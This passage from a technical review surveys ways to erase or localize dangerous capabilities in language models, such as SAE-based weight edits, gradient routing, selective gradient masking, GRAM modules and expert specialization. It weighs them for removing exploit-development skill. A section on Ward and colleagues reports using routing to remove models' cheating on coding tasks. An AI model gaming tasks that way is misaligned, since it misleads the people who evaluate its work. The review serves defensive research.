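It is also possible to take a feature out of the weights directly. An MLP's output is a sum of vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation:

MLP output = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors *v*<sub>*i*</sub> themselves into features. In an invented example, a neuron's vector is 3 × (Harry Potter) + 2 × (chess). Deleting the neuron would remove both features, but changing the 3 to zero or a negative number and rebuilding the vector would remove only Harry Potter. The edited vector replaces the original in the model, so the removal doesn't rely on a separate step that someone could switch off.

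The experiments covered 11 subjects, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the erased subject fell to 8% of its original level, while accuracy on similar subjects stayed at 88% and general knowledge at 99%. The edited model was then fine-tuned on text about the subject, with anything that contained the test answers filtered out. Accuracy returned to 65% of the original level, compared with 93% to 103% for four other methods. This edit was therefore harder to reverse than the others, but fine-tuning still restored most of the accuracy.

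The method depends on the autoencoder having a feature that closely matches the subject. It worked well for baseball and golf but worse for uranium, where the features didn't match closely. This could be a serious problem for exploit development. Gur-Arieh and colleagues pick features by the words they make more likely, which suits a subject with its own names and terms. An exploit consists mostly of the same tokens as any other program and differs in how its steps fit together.

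### Features for narrow targets

Two studies from 2026 suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to suppressing targets that closely resemble what the model should keep. Both taught models facts about invented authors, then tried to suppress the facts about some authors while preserving the rest.

According to Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, part of the problem is the training objective. An autoencoder improves its score more by reconstructing something that varies a lot than something that varies little, even if the latter is important to the model. In one layer of a Qwen model, they compared the three strongest directions in background text with the three strongest left in the target text after removing the background directions. The background directions carried about 329 times as much variation. An autoencoder can therefore score well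 while blending the target into broader features.

One method adds a term to the training objective that rewards similar features for different wordings of the same facts and different features for background text. Before this change, the five most selective features for each author were about 1.9 times as active on that author as on background text. With the new objective and a separate block of features for the targets, the ratio was 24.5. Suppressing the new features did much less damage than suppressing ordinary ones, and was competitive with RMU.

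Having more features also helps, at least in larger models. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) divided the loss that suppression added on forgotten authors by the loss it added on retained ones. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 64,000, this ratio rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in a Llama model with a billion parameters but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small.

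So some apparent entanglement comes from the autoencoder rather than the model, and better autoencoders might separate exploit development from programming more cleanly. However, both studies targeted facts rather than skills, in models of up to about 2 billion parameters, and neither method changes the weights.

### Choosing which components to train

A developer can also locate the relevant components and fine-tune only those. Whether this helps may depend on how the components are located. Evidence against it comes from causal tracing, which is a poor guide to where editing succeeds. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues compared localization methods on facts about which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

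Guo and colleagues suspected that causal tracing and attribution patching would mostly pick out the components that extract the answer. To find the layers that look up the fact, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned each selection of components to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, keeping the number of parameters about the same across selections.

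To test robustness, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy when the components had been chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% when the edit had targeted the lookup layers. Consistent with this, the classifiers could still read the original sport in the early layers with almost 100% accuracy after edits guided by effects on the output.

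This is good evidence that the choice of components can matter a lot, but it rests on one task. Whichever components had changed, the true answers were easy to relearn when the edit covered every athlete in a sport, and too hard to relearn on a broader set of facts. Nobody seems to have replicated the result directly. Boglioni and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about precise targeting, but only for locations they had imposed during training. For a composite skill, it isn't clear what would correspond to the lookup.

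### Making circuits easier to separate

Two newer lines of research try to find network components better suited to removal. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a trained network's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. The method learns to predict which pieces matter for a given input, and randomly weakens the others during training to check that the output stays the same. If a piece mattered only for exploits, a developer could subtract it from the weights without removing any neurons.

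Merullo and colleagues also deleted pieces of weight matrices in the edit that damaged arithmetic and spared logic, but they chose the pieces by curvature. The learned decomposition is more ambitious and much less developed. The 2025 paper demonstrated it on toy models, which are useful because researchers know what the right pieces are, but these models have nothing like a programming skill.

The other route is to train a network whose circuits are sparse from the start, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did at OpenAI with the models that close quotation marks. Larger models gave a better balance between performance and simple circuits, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has. They also reported early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary dense ones.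 That may be the more practical use, since few developers would accept a much weaker model in exchange for simpler circuits.

### Where circuit ablation breaks down

A network can have backup components that take over when others fail. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, which involves how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had contributed little began to do the same job. Training a mask over all the connections at once is more likely to find these backups than testing components one by one, but further training of the model could still strengthen routes it wasn't using.

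Circuits can also be incomplete in a way that the usual tests don't reveal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in any ablation experiment, including the type of component, the value that replaces it and the token positions, which earlier studies combined in many different ways. As with the invented four-neuron network, a circuit can look sufficient with one replacement value and insufficient with another. Ablating the circuit may then remove the skill in the experimenter's setup but not in ordinary use.

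Finally, a circuit found on narrow prompts may be only one instance of a broader skill. In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) discuss induction, the skill of continuing "A B … A" with "B". Researchers find different attention heads for induction when they use different prompts, so ablating the heads found with one set of prompts could leave the skill working on others. A developer who used short programs with one kind of flaw to locate exploit development would face the same risk.

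Chen and colleagues instead searched for whole paths through GPT-2 Small that recur across many examples of a skill but not in altered versions of the text that don't require the skill. They studied three skills that build on each other: using the previous token, induction, and learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. Removing the paths for the simplest skill reduced accuracy on all three to 8% or less, as one would expect if the harder skills depend on it. But removing the paths for either harder skill also reduced accuracy on the simplest one to 1% or less.

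This result suggests that a composite skill is hard to remove without damaging its component skills, because its circuit contains theirs. But Chen and colleagues had already pruned the network almost to the minimum needed for each answer, so nearly any large cut would have broken it. A fairer test would start from the full network and cut only the paths that the composite skill uses and the simpler skills don't. For exploit development, that would mean comparing the paths used to write exploits with those used to fix bugs in the same programs, and cutting only the ones never used for bug fixes.

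## Training a capability into chosen parameters by masking gradients

To cut only the private paths of a composite skill, a developer must first find them, and in an ordinary network they may be too entangled with everything else to find. A developer who controls training can instead choose in advance where the network learns a capability. Boglioni and colleagues did this with facts, which made them easy to erase. Gradient routing extends the idea to whole subjects by controlling which parameters each training example may update. The developer can then delete the parameters trained on the unwanted subject.

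### Gradient routing

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed altering the backward pass differently for different training examples. Working back from the loss, the gradient at each component *v* becomes:

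gradient at *v* = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> α<sub>*vu*</sub> × (gradient at *u*) × (∂*u*/∂*v*)

The sum covers every component *u* that *v* feeds into directly, and ∂*u*/∂*v* is how fast *u* changes with *v*. The developer chooses the mask weights α for each example. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The forward pass doesn't change, so the masks affect what the network learns from an example but not what it predicts for that example.

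Cloud and colleagues used this to remove capabilities in three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the network from scratch on all the data, but steer what it learns from labeled forget examples into the new neurons.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

Anyone who can label the forget examples could also leave them out of the training data, so the case for routing rests on the labels being imperfect. Labeling an enormous training set requires a classifier that uses little compute per document, and such classifiers make a lot of mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology from O'Brien and colleagues (2025). Its recall was 98%, so it would miss 20 out of 1,000 hazardous documents. Its precision was only 44%, so along with the 980 it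 caught, it would flag about 1,250 harmless ones. Filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data.

Making a classifier stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The missed documents may also matter more in larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something. Labels for exploit development would probably be even worse, because an ordinary bug report can explain a flaw well enough for someone to exploit it.

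Cloud and colleagues first compared routing with filtering on a model of 28 million parameters trained to write children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed the topic more thoroughly than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forget stories. When all of them had labels, filtering was the hardest to reverse. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

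A trial on a model with 0.7 billion parameters was less convincing. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 nats on virology text, but by 1.9 nats on ordinary web text. After further training on web text and two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on virology text and 0.03 nats above it on web text. However, the amount of retraining differed between the two kinds of text. In a fairer test, the virology loss ended about 0.1 nats above its original level, while the loss on web text almost fully recovered.

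### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. In every transformer block, they set aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons as forget parameters. Everything else counts as retain parameters, normally including the embeddings. The training data comes in three groups:

| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters updated |
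|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget | Whole network | Gradients of retain parameters set to zero | Forget only |
| Labeled retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Ordinary | Retain only |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | Ordinary | Both |

Training on labeled forget data updates only the forget parameters, which can still build on what the rest of the network has learned. Training on labeled retain data runs the network without the forget parameters, which prepares it for their removal. Data that the classifier can't label confidently can go in the unlabeled group, on which the network trains normally. After training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero.

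The main difference from the 2024 method is what gets masked. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, while Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient as usual and then discard the updates to retain parameters. An invented example shows why this matters. An input of 2 goes to one forget neuron and one retain neuron, and the network adds up their outputs. The forget neuron has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 1, so its activation is 1. The retain neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, so its activation is 2. If the gradient at the sum is 1, a labeled forget example produces these gradients:

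| Gradient for | Ordinary training | Masking the retain neuron's activation gradient | Masking the retain neuron's parameter gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget neuron, incoming weight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forget neuron, outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retain neuron, incoming weight | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Retain neuron, outgoing weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The input, which earlier layers supply | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

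Masking the activation gradient has two drawbacks that masking the parameter gradients avoids. The retain neuron's outgoing weight still learns from the forget example, because its gradient is the neuron's activation times the gradient at the sum, and neither passes through the mask. Earlier layers also receive a distorted gradient (0.5 instead of 3.5), which makes it harder for their forget parameters to learn.

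When Shilov and colleagues tried the older method on Wikipedia, it finished training with about the same losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through. The older method also left some layers unmasked, which may explain part of the gap.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens and were the forget set. In each block, the forget parameters were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. A random tenth of the other articles were labeled as retain data, and the rest were unlabeled.

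Shilov and colleagues compared this model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which are likely to contain some biology. They converted the losses into a compute penalty, which is easier to interpret. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less training.

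| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and its biology loss was also higher at any given loss on general subjects. On general subjects, the masked model performed like a model trained with about 5% to 6% less compute. The filtered models improved on those subjects because they used the compute saved on biology to train on other articles. The researchers got similar results when they removed articles about the military and warfare.

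The penalty on related subjects is the most worrying figure for composite capabilities. It was 38% with masking and only 7% with the weak filter, even though the masked model had trained on every article about medicine and chemistry. Some of what it learned from those articles was probably stored in the forget parameters and removed with them. If the same happened with exploits, the model would get worse at debugging and reading code.

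It is also unclear how much biology knowledge there was to delete. The masked model had a biology penalty of 85% even before ablation, so it had never learned the subject well. Perhaps there were too few forget parameters or the masks were too strict, in which case the experiment mostly prevented the model from learning biology instead of confining that knowledge to removable parameters. A looser version, with 256 forget neurons per block and fewer masked weights, is better evidence of localization. Its biology penalty rose from 30% before ablation to 88% afterward, with almost no damage to general subjects.

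The removal was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one took 325. An ordinary model treated with RMU, the post-hoc unlearning method, took 50. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens, so the masked model needed about 92 million and the RMU model about 13 million.

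A model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. To check this, the researchers retrained earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, which were no better than the masked model on general subjects. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. But its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge must have been easier to recover.

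### Absorption

Unlabeled forget examples that update every parameter could teach the retain parameters the subject that the developer wants to remove. Cloud and colleagues proposed that absorption limits this. The labeled examples first build features for the subject in the forget parameters. Those features are also active on unlabeled examples and help to predict them, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

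The gradient of the loss shows how this could work. When the network gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the gradient pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. Suppose the retain parameters alone would give the correct token in an unlabeled biology article a probability of 0.1, so the push would be 0.9. If the forget parameters raise the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, and the retain parameters get a ninth of the training signal. For this reason, the online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes the forget region as a path of least resistance. It adds that the region must be large enough to hold the knowledge.

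This explanation requires the forget parameters to be active on unlabeled examples, and one comparison supports that. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which sends labeled forget stories through one set of MLPs and all other stories through another, so unlabeled stories about trees never reached the forget MLPs. Deleting those MLPs removed the subject only when every forget story had a label.

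Absorption can also reach beyond the labeled subject. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token for "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado and Texas. Wybitul and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in their entanglement study, where they trained models with different amounts of selective gradient masking. More masking separated biology from the other subjects, but it also moved medicine, chemistry and the environment slightly away from the rest, even though training had treated all the non-biology subjects the same way. They suspect that biology content in the articles on those three subjects caused the shift.

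Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly in a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They gave the finished model new stories without any masking and measured how strongly each story would update each group of parameters:

relative gradient norm = length of the gradient / length of the parameter vector

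Spanish stories mainly updated the forget parameters, and English stories mainly updated the retain parameters. The forget parameters also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts. However, the retain parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size. The model had trained with perfect labels, so the test doesn't directly show what happens when some labels are missing.

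Later work makes the explanation less certain. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to stop models from cheating on tasks. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work. Half of the records involved cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. After ablation, the model didn't cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when it was prompted to. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. These figures come from one training run per method, but the labels clearly covered far less than the ablation removed.

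Ward and colleagues nevertheless call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests on toy tasks, the gradient norms didn't separate as strongly as in the Spanish experiment. They also distinguish two possible effects. The total update may be smaller because the forget parameters already predict an example well, or a smaller share of the update may go to the retain parameters. The calculation with 0.9 and 0.1 illustrates the first effect, while the gradient norms mainly concern the second. Either effect would protect the retain parameters, so the evidence that routing works is stronger than the evidence for why it works.

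### Leakage

Shilov and colleagues used the bilingual model to measure how much the retain parameters learn from forget examples that the labels miss. They left a fifth of the Spanish data, about 144 million tokens, among the unlabeled data, and recorded the loss on Spanish after ablation. They then trained ordinary models on all the English data plus various small amounts of Spanish, and found that about 965,000 tokens of Spanish produced the same loss.

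leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

The model kept only as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than a million. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. With masking, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. It fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

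This result is impressive, but it may make the method look better than it is. Ablation can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which inflates the loss without removing much knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the output scores, but they skipped the correction here to keep the comparison simple. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two share few words. Exploits use the same programming languages as other software, so matching an unlabeled program to the right parameters may be much harder.

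Masking's advantage over filtering also depends on how accurate the labels are. In further tests on the bilingual data, masking helped most when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. When they caught all of it, filtering removed Spanish just as well and generally left the model better at English. One reader of the online essay objected that performance will probably decide which method leading developers choose. A 5% penalty would be expensive in a very large training run, although it might be worth accepting to remove a dangerous capability that no filter can catch.

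### From small models and subjects to skills

Shilov and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. Their models were far smaller than current ones and too weak for tests of dangerous capabilities to be informative. The researchers therefore measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Biology also probably made up a larger share of the Wikipedia data than hazardous material does of a real training set.

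The limit on size is already less serious. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a related method that uses modules a developer can switch on and off.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted selective gradient masking to three finished models, two of which have 26 and 35 billion parameters. Each layer of these models contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers added new experts, let hazardous text update only those, and later deleted them. They also tested the models on questions instead of measuring only the loss.

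Masking was much less effective on a model that already had the knowledge, because the masks kept new knowledge out of the old experts but did little about what was already there. In one of the three models, masking and deletion alone lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 83.4% to 68.4%. The complete method also trains the model to send hazardous text to the new experts, and applies RMU after deleting them. In the 35-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 82.4% to 80.7%. None of the general tests required writing a program, so damage to programming could have gone unnoticed.

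The biggest gap is that exploit development is a composite skill, not a subject like biology or Spanish. During training on labeled exploits, the forward pass would use the whole network, including what the retain parameters had learned about reading code and planning. The forget parameters would only have to learn the part specific to exploit development, so deleting them would leave the shared parts of the skill in place.

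Testing this on the parity task would take little compute. A researcher could route examples of the composite ABC to a few chosen neurons, label A, B and C as retain data, and check whether ablating those neurons removed only ABC. Cloud and colleagues caution that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and hope only that routing makes the trade-off more efficient.

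Exploit development also lacks the perfectly clear labels that parity has. As with filtering, a model may pick up much of the skill from ordinary code, so routing every known exploit to the forget parameters might not keep the skill out of the retain parameters. Absorption would help if ordinary code activated the forget parameters too. But the more the forget parameters learned from ordinary code, the more programming ability the model would lose when the developer deleted them.

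## Training capabilities into separate modules

Selective gradient masking produces a model with one removable part, but a company may want several. For example, it might offer virology capabilities to a vetted laboratory, cybersecurity capabilities to a security firm, and neither to the public. It could train a separate model on filtered data for each group of users, but each model would require a full training run. Roland and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all the versions from a single run.

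### How GRAM works

In each layer of a transformer, GRAM keeps one large MLP as the core and adds a small MLP, or module, for each restricted subject. The output is the sum of whichever parts are on:

*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m*<sub>*i*</sub>*E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

*E*<sub>1</sub> is the core MLP, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is always 1. Every other *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is a module, with *m*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. To remove virology, the developer switches off the virology module in every layer or deletes its weights.

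During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts are on and which have their weights updated. In this table, "core" includes the attention heads and embeddings.

| Text in the batch | Parts that are on | Parts that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module with probability *p*<sub>cr</sub> | All the parts that are on |
| Restricted subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the core with probability *p*<sub>as</sub> |
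| Unlabeled | Core and all modules | Everything |

A low *p*<sub>as</sub> keeps more of the restricted subject out of the core. The setting *p*<sub>cr</sub> is meant to make the model work well on general text whether or not a module is on. A third setting, *p*<sub>af</sub>, controls how often training uses text from each restricted subject.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues express losses as compute ratios. They first fit a curve to an ordinary model's loss on a subject after *s* training steps:

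*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−α</sup>

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss) / (steps it needs to reach its own final loss)

Suppose *A* = 10, *s*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and α = 0.1, and the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps. Its final loss is 10 × 100,000<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 3.16. Suppose also that a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.30 on virology papers, about 4% higher. The ordinary model reached that loss after (10/3.30)<sup>10</sup> steps, or about 65,000, so the compute ratio is 0.65, equivalent to about a third less training.

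The compute ratio is 1 minus the compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues used. Ideally it would be at least 1 for everything the model keeps and 0 for everything it loses. In the GRAM experiments, even perfect filtering left the ratio for the filtered topics far above 0, probably because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict most of the ordinary language in one. In a few sample sentences, switching off a GRAM module mainly raised the loss on specialist words such as "latency" and "fission".

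Roland and colleagues tested the settings on 26-million-parameter models that they trained on 2 million children's stories. Four of the 48 story topics, including aliens and deadlines, had modules. Raising *p*<sub>as</sub> from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. Letting the core learn from restricted text therefore made the model more competent but the removal less thorough.

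Moderate values of *p*<sub>cr</sub> worked best. At 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never processed general stories. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off.

### Four restricted subjects

The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters. The general training text consisted of 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages, 2.4 billion tokens of code in languages other than Lisp, and 160 million tokens of scientific papers on many subjects. There were four restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each:

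- virology papers from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical research
- arXiv papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems
- nuclear physics papers from arXiv and a US Department of Energy repository
- Lisp programs from The Stack, a large collection of code

The general papers helped ensure that a difference in loss reflected knowledge of a subject rather than familiarity with how papers look. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP and totaled about 49 million parameters across the layers.

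Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three main alternatives. Data filtering took five training runs, one on general text alone and the others on general text plus one restricted subject each. The second alternative added a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each subject to a frozen model trained only on general text. The third, a post-hoc unlearning method called MaxEnt, trained the ordinary model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on text about the removed subjects.

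GRAM and the adapters performed nearly the same as filtering on general, retained and removed subjects, while using a fifth as much training compute. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. This largely reversed MaxEnt's removal, but GRAM and the adapters resisted it about as well as filtering did.

The story experiment gave similar results:

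| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The models with adapters had the lowest ratio on removed topics, but they were also worse at general stories. The gap between general and removed topics was smallest for adapters, at 0.15, compared with 0.17 for GRAM and 0.18 for filtering.

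One story opens with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring outside his house. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. Without the module, the model could still write a story, but it no longer connected the whirring to aliens.

Lisp is the most relevant of the four real subjects to composite capabilities, because it is closely related to other programming skills that the model should keep. The main results average all four subjects and measure only how well the models predict text, so they don't show whether the model lost the ability to write working Lisp programs or kept its full ability in other languages. Similarly, a model that gets worse at predicting academic security papers isn't necessarily worse at writing exploits.

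### Missing labels, combined modules and larger models

GRAM had its clearest advantage when Roland and colleagues withheld half the labels when training models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabeled text as general, so their core models learned the restricted subjects from it. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 for both of those methods and 0.60 for GRAM. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99, so a general loss of ability can't explain much of the difference.

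The researchers attribute this result to absorption, though they haven't tested that explanation directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller, at 1.25% of the ordinary MLP's size, to get good performance. Real labels don't go missing at random. A classifier might consistently overlook one kind of hazardous document, which would leave the module few labeled examples of it to specialize on. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open problem.

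GRAM's modules also combined better than the adapters did. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on, even though training on labeled text had never switched on more than one module at a time. Adding all four adapters together made predictions worse on every subject. If the modules work in any combination, one training run with four of them provides 16 versions of the model. It is unclear why they combine so well.

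Roland and colleagues then trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the general text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models improve on virology papers mostly by learning general language, while larger ones learn more virology, so removal takes more from them. They add that, despite the falling ratio, larger models still predict the removed subjects better than smaller ones do in absolute terms.

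The largest GRAM model, with 5 billion parameters, did surprisingly well on virology when it kept its virology module, probably because of a change in the training procedure. Large models process each training step as a series of small batches and add up the gradients. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the batches in a step followed the same routing, which weakened what the modules learned. To compensate, the researchers used restricted text three to four times as often. The largest run fixed the problem by mixing different kinds of batches in each step, but still used the extra restricted text.

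A comparison at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Mixing the batches raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged (0.70 and 0.69). The anomaly is therefore not evidence that removal gets better or worse at 5 billion parameters. Still, the researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

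### Whether routing is necessary

The adapters are a serious challenge to the case for gradient routing. The model underneath them was never trained on labeled restricted text, so deleting an adapter restores exactly the filtered model. GRAM doesn't have this guarantee, because about half of the restricted batches also updated the core in the main experiment (*p*<sub>as</sub> = 0.5).

Adapters probably did well because each one had little to learn. The frozen model already covered English, several programming languages and the general form of scientific papers, so each adapter only had to add what was specific to its subject. It had as many parameters as a GRAM module and was trained on only 40 million tokens. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that training on so little data in a single pass favors adapters. Adapters might not do as well if a subject required much more training.

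The researchers also tested whether the type of module mattered. In models of 100 million parameters, they trained adapters with GRAM's procedure and small MLPs with the adapters' procedure. The training procedure affected the results more than the type of module, which made little difference.

Routing seems unnecessary when the labels are accurate and the restricted subject is small, because a developer can filter the subject out of the training data, train a general model and add the subject back with an adapter. Routing is more useful when many labels are missing, which is likely for exploit development, or when users need several restricted subjects at once.

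The adapters' success is also consistent with the idea that a capability has a small part of its own, which builds on general skills shared with other capabilities. This evidence is indirect because three of the four subjects are mainly bodies of knowledge.

### Dividing a model into experts

GRAM's shared core distinguishes it from DEMix. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight MLPs of equal size, one for each source of text, such as court opinions or medical papers. The sources shared only the rest of the network, including the attention heads and embeddings.

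To test removal, Gururangan and colleagues switched off the MLPs for one source at a time. In their smallest model, this raised average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the removed source from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on that source. The increase was about five sixths of the gap between the full model and the one never trained on the source. The remaining knowledge was presumably in the shared parameters. Gururangan and colleagues warn that, because the model has shared parameters, removing a source's MLPs doesn't guarantee complete forgetting.

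DEMix performed much worse when the restricted subjects were small. In the story experiment, its compute ratio was only 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on retained ones. Roland and colleagues explain that without a shared core MLP, each expert has to learn basic language separately. This problem would be worse for a separate exploit development expert, which would need its own copy of much of the model's programming ability.

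Many large models already contain experts, with a router that assigns tokens to them. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that in one such model, the assignment depended mainly on the token itself, regardless of its context. If the experts specialized by subject instead, a developer could delete the dangerous ones.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined the 20 features that best predicted the use of each expert in one layer of GPT-OSS-20B. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 features in the same group, while 20 features chosen at random would cover about 17 groups. The experts' features covered 11.3 groups on average, so the experts had some thematic coherence but covered many unrelated topics.

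Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Training also usually encourages the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, which splits each topic among many experts if a batch covers only a few topics.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives more support to specialization, identifying a class of experts that focus on broad topics. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) may reconcile these findings. It reports that neurons specialized for a subject are concentrated in a few experts, but that the neurons for different subjects overlap and the experts have no clear subject boundaries. If so, deleting an expert would remove part of the target subject along with parts of others. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), there is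 no reason to expect routing to match human categories unless training explicitly aims for it.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changed the training to encourage experts to specialize. It restricted all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts and balanced the use of experts across many documents instead of a few. The model had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and its training required no subject labels. Its experts grouped around themes such as health and politics, while an ordinary model's experts grouped around features such as prepositions.

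Wang, Bhagia and Min then kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject. Accuracy on questions about that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in an ordinary model. They suggest that a developer could also switch off the experts for risky subjects, but they didn't test this, and the model might still do well on a subject without those experts.

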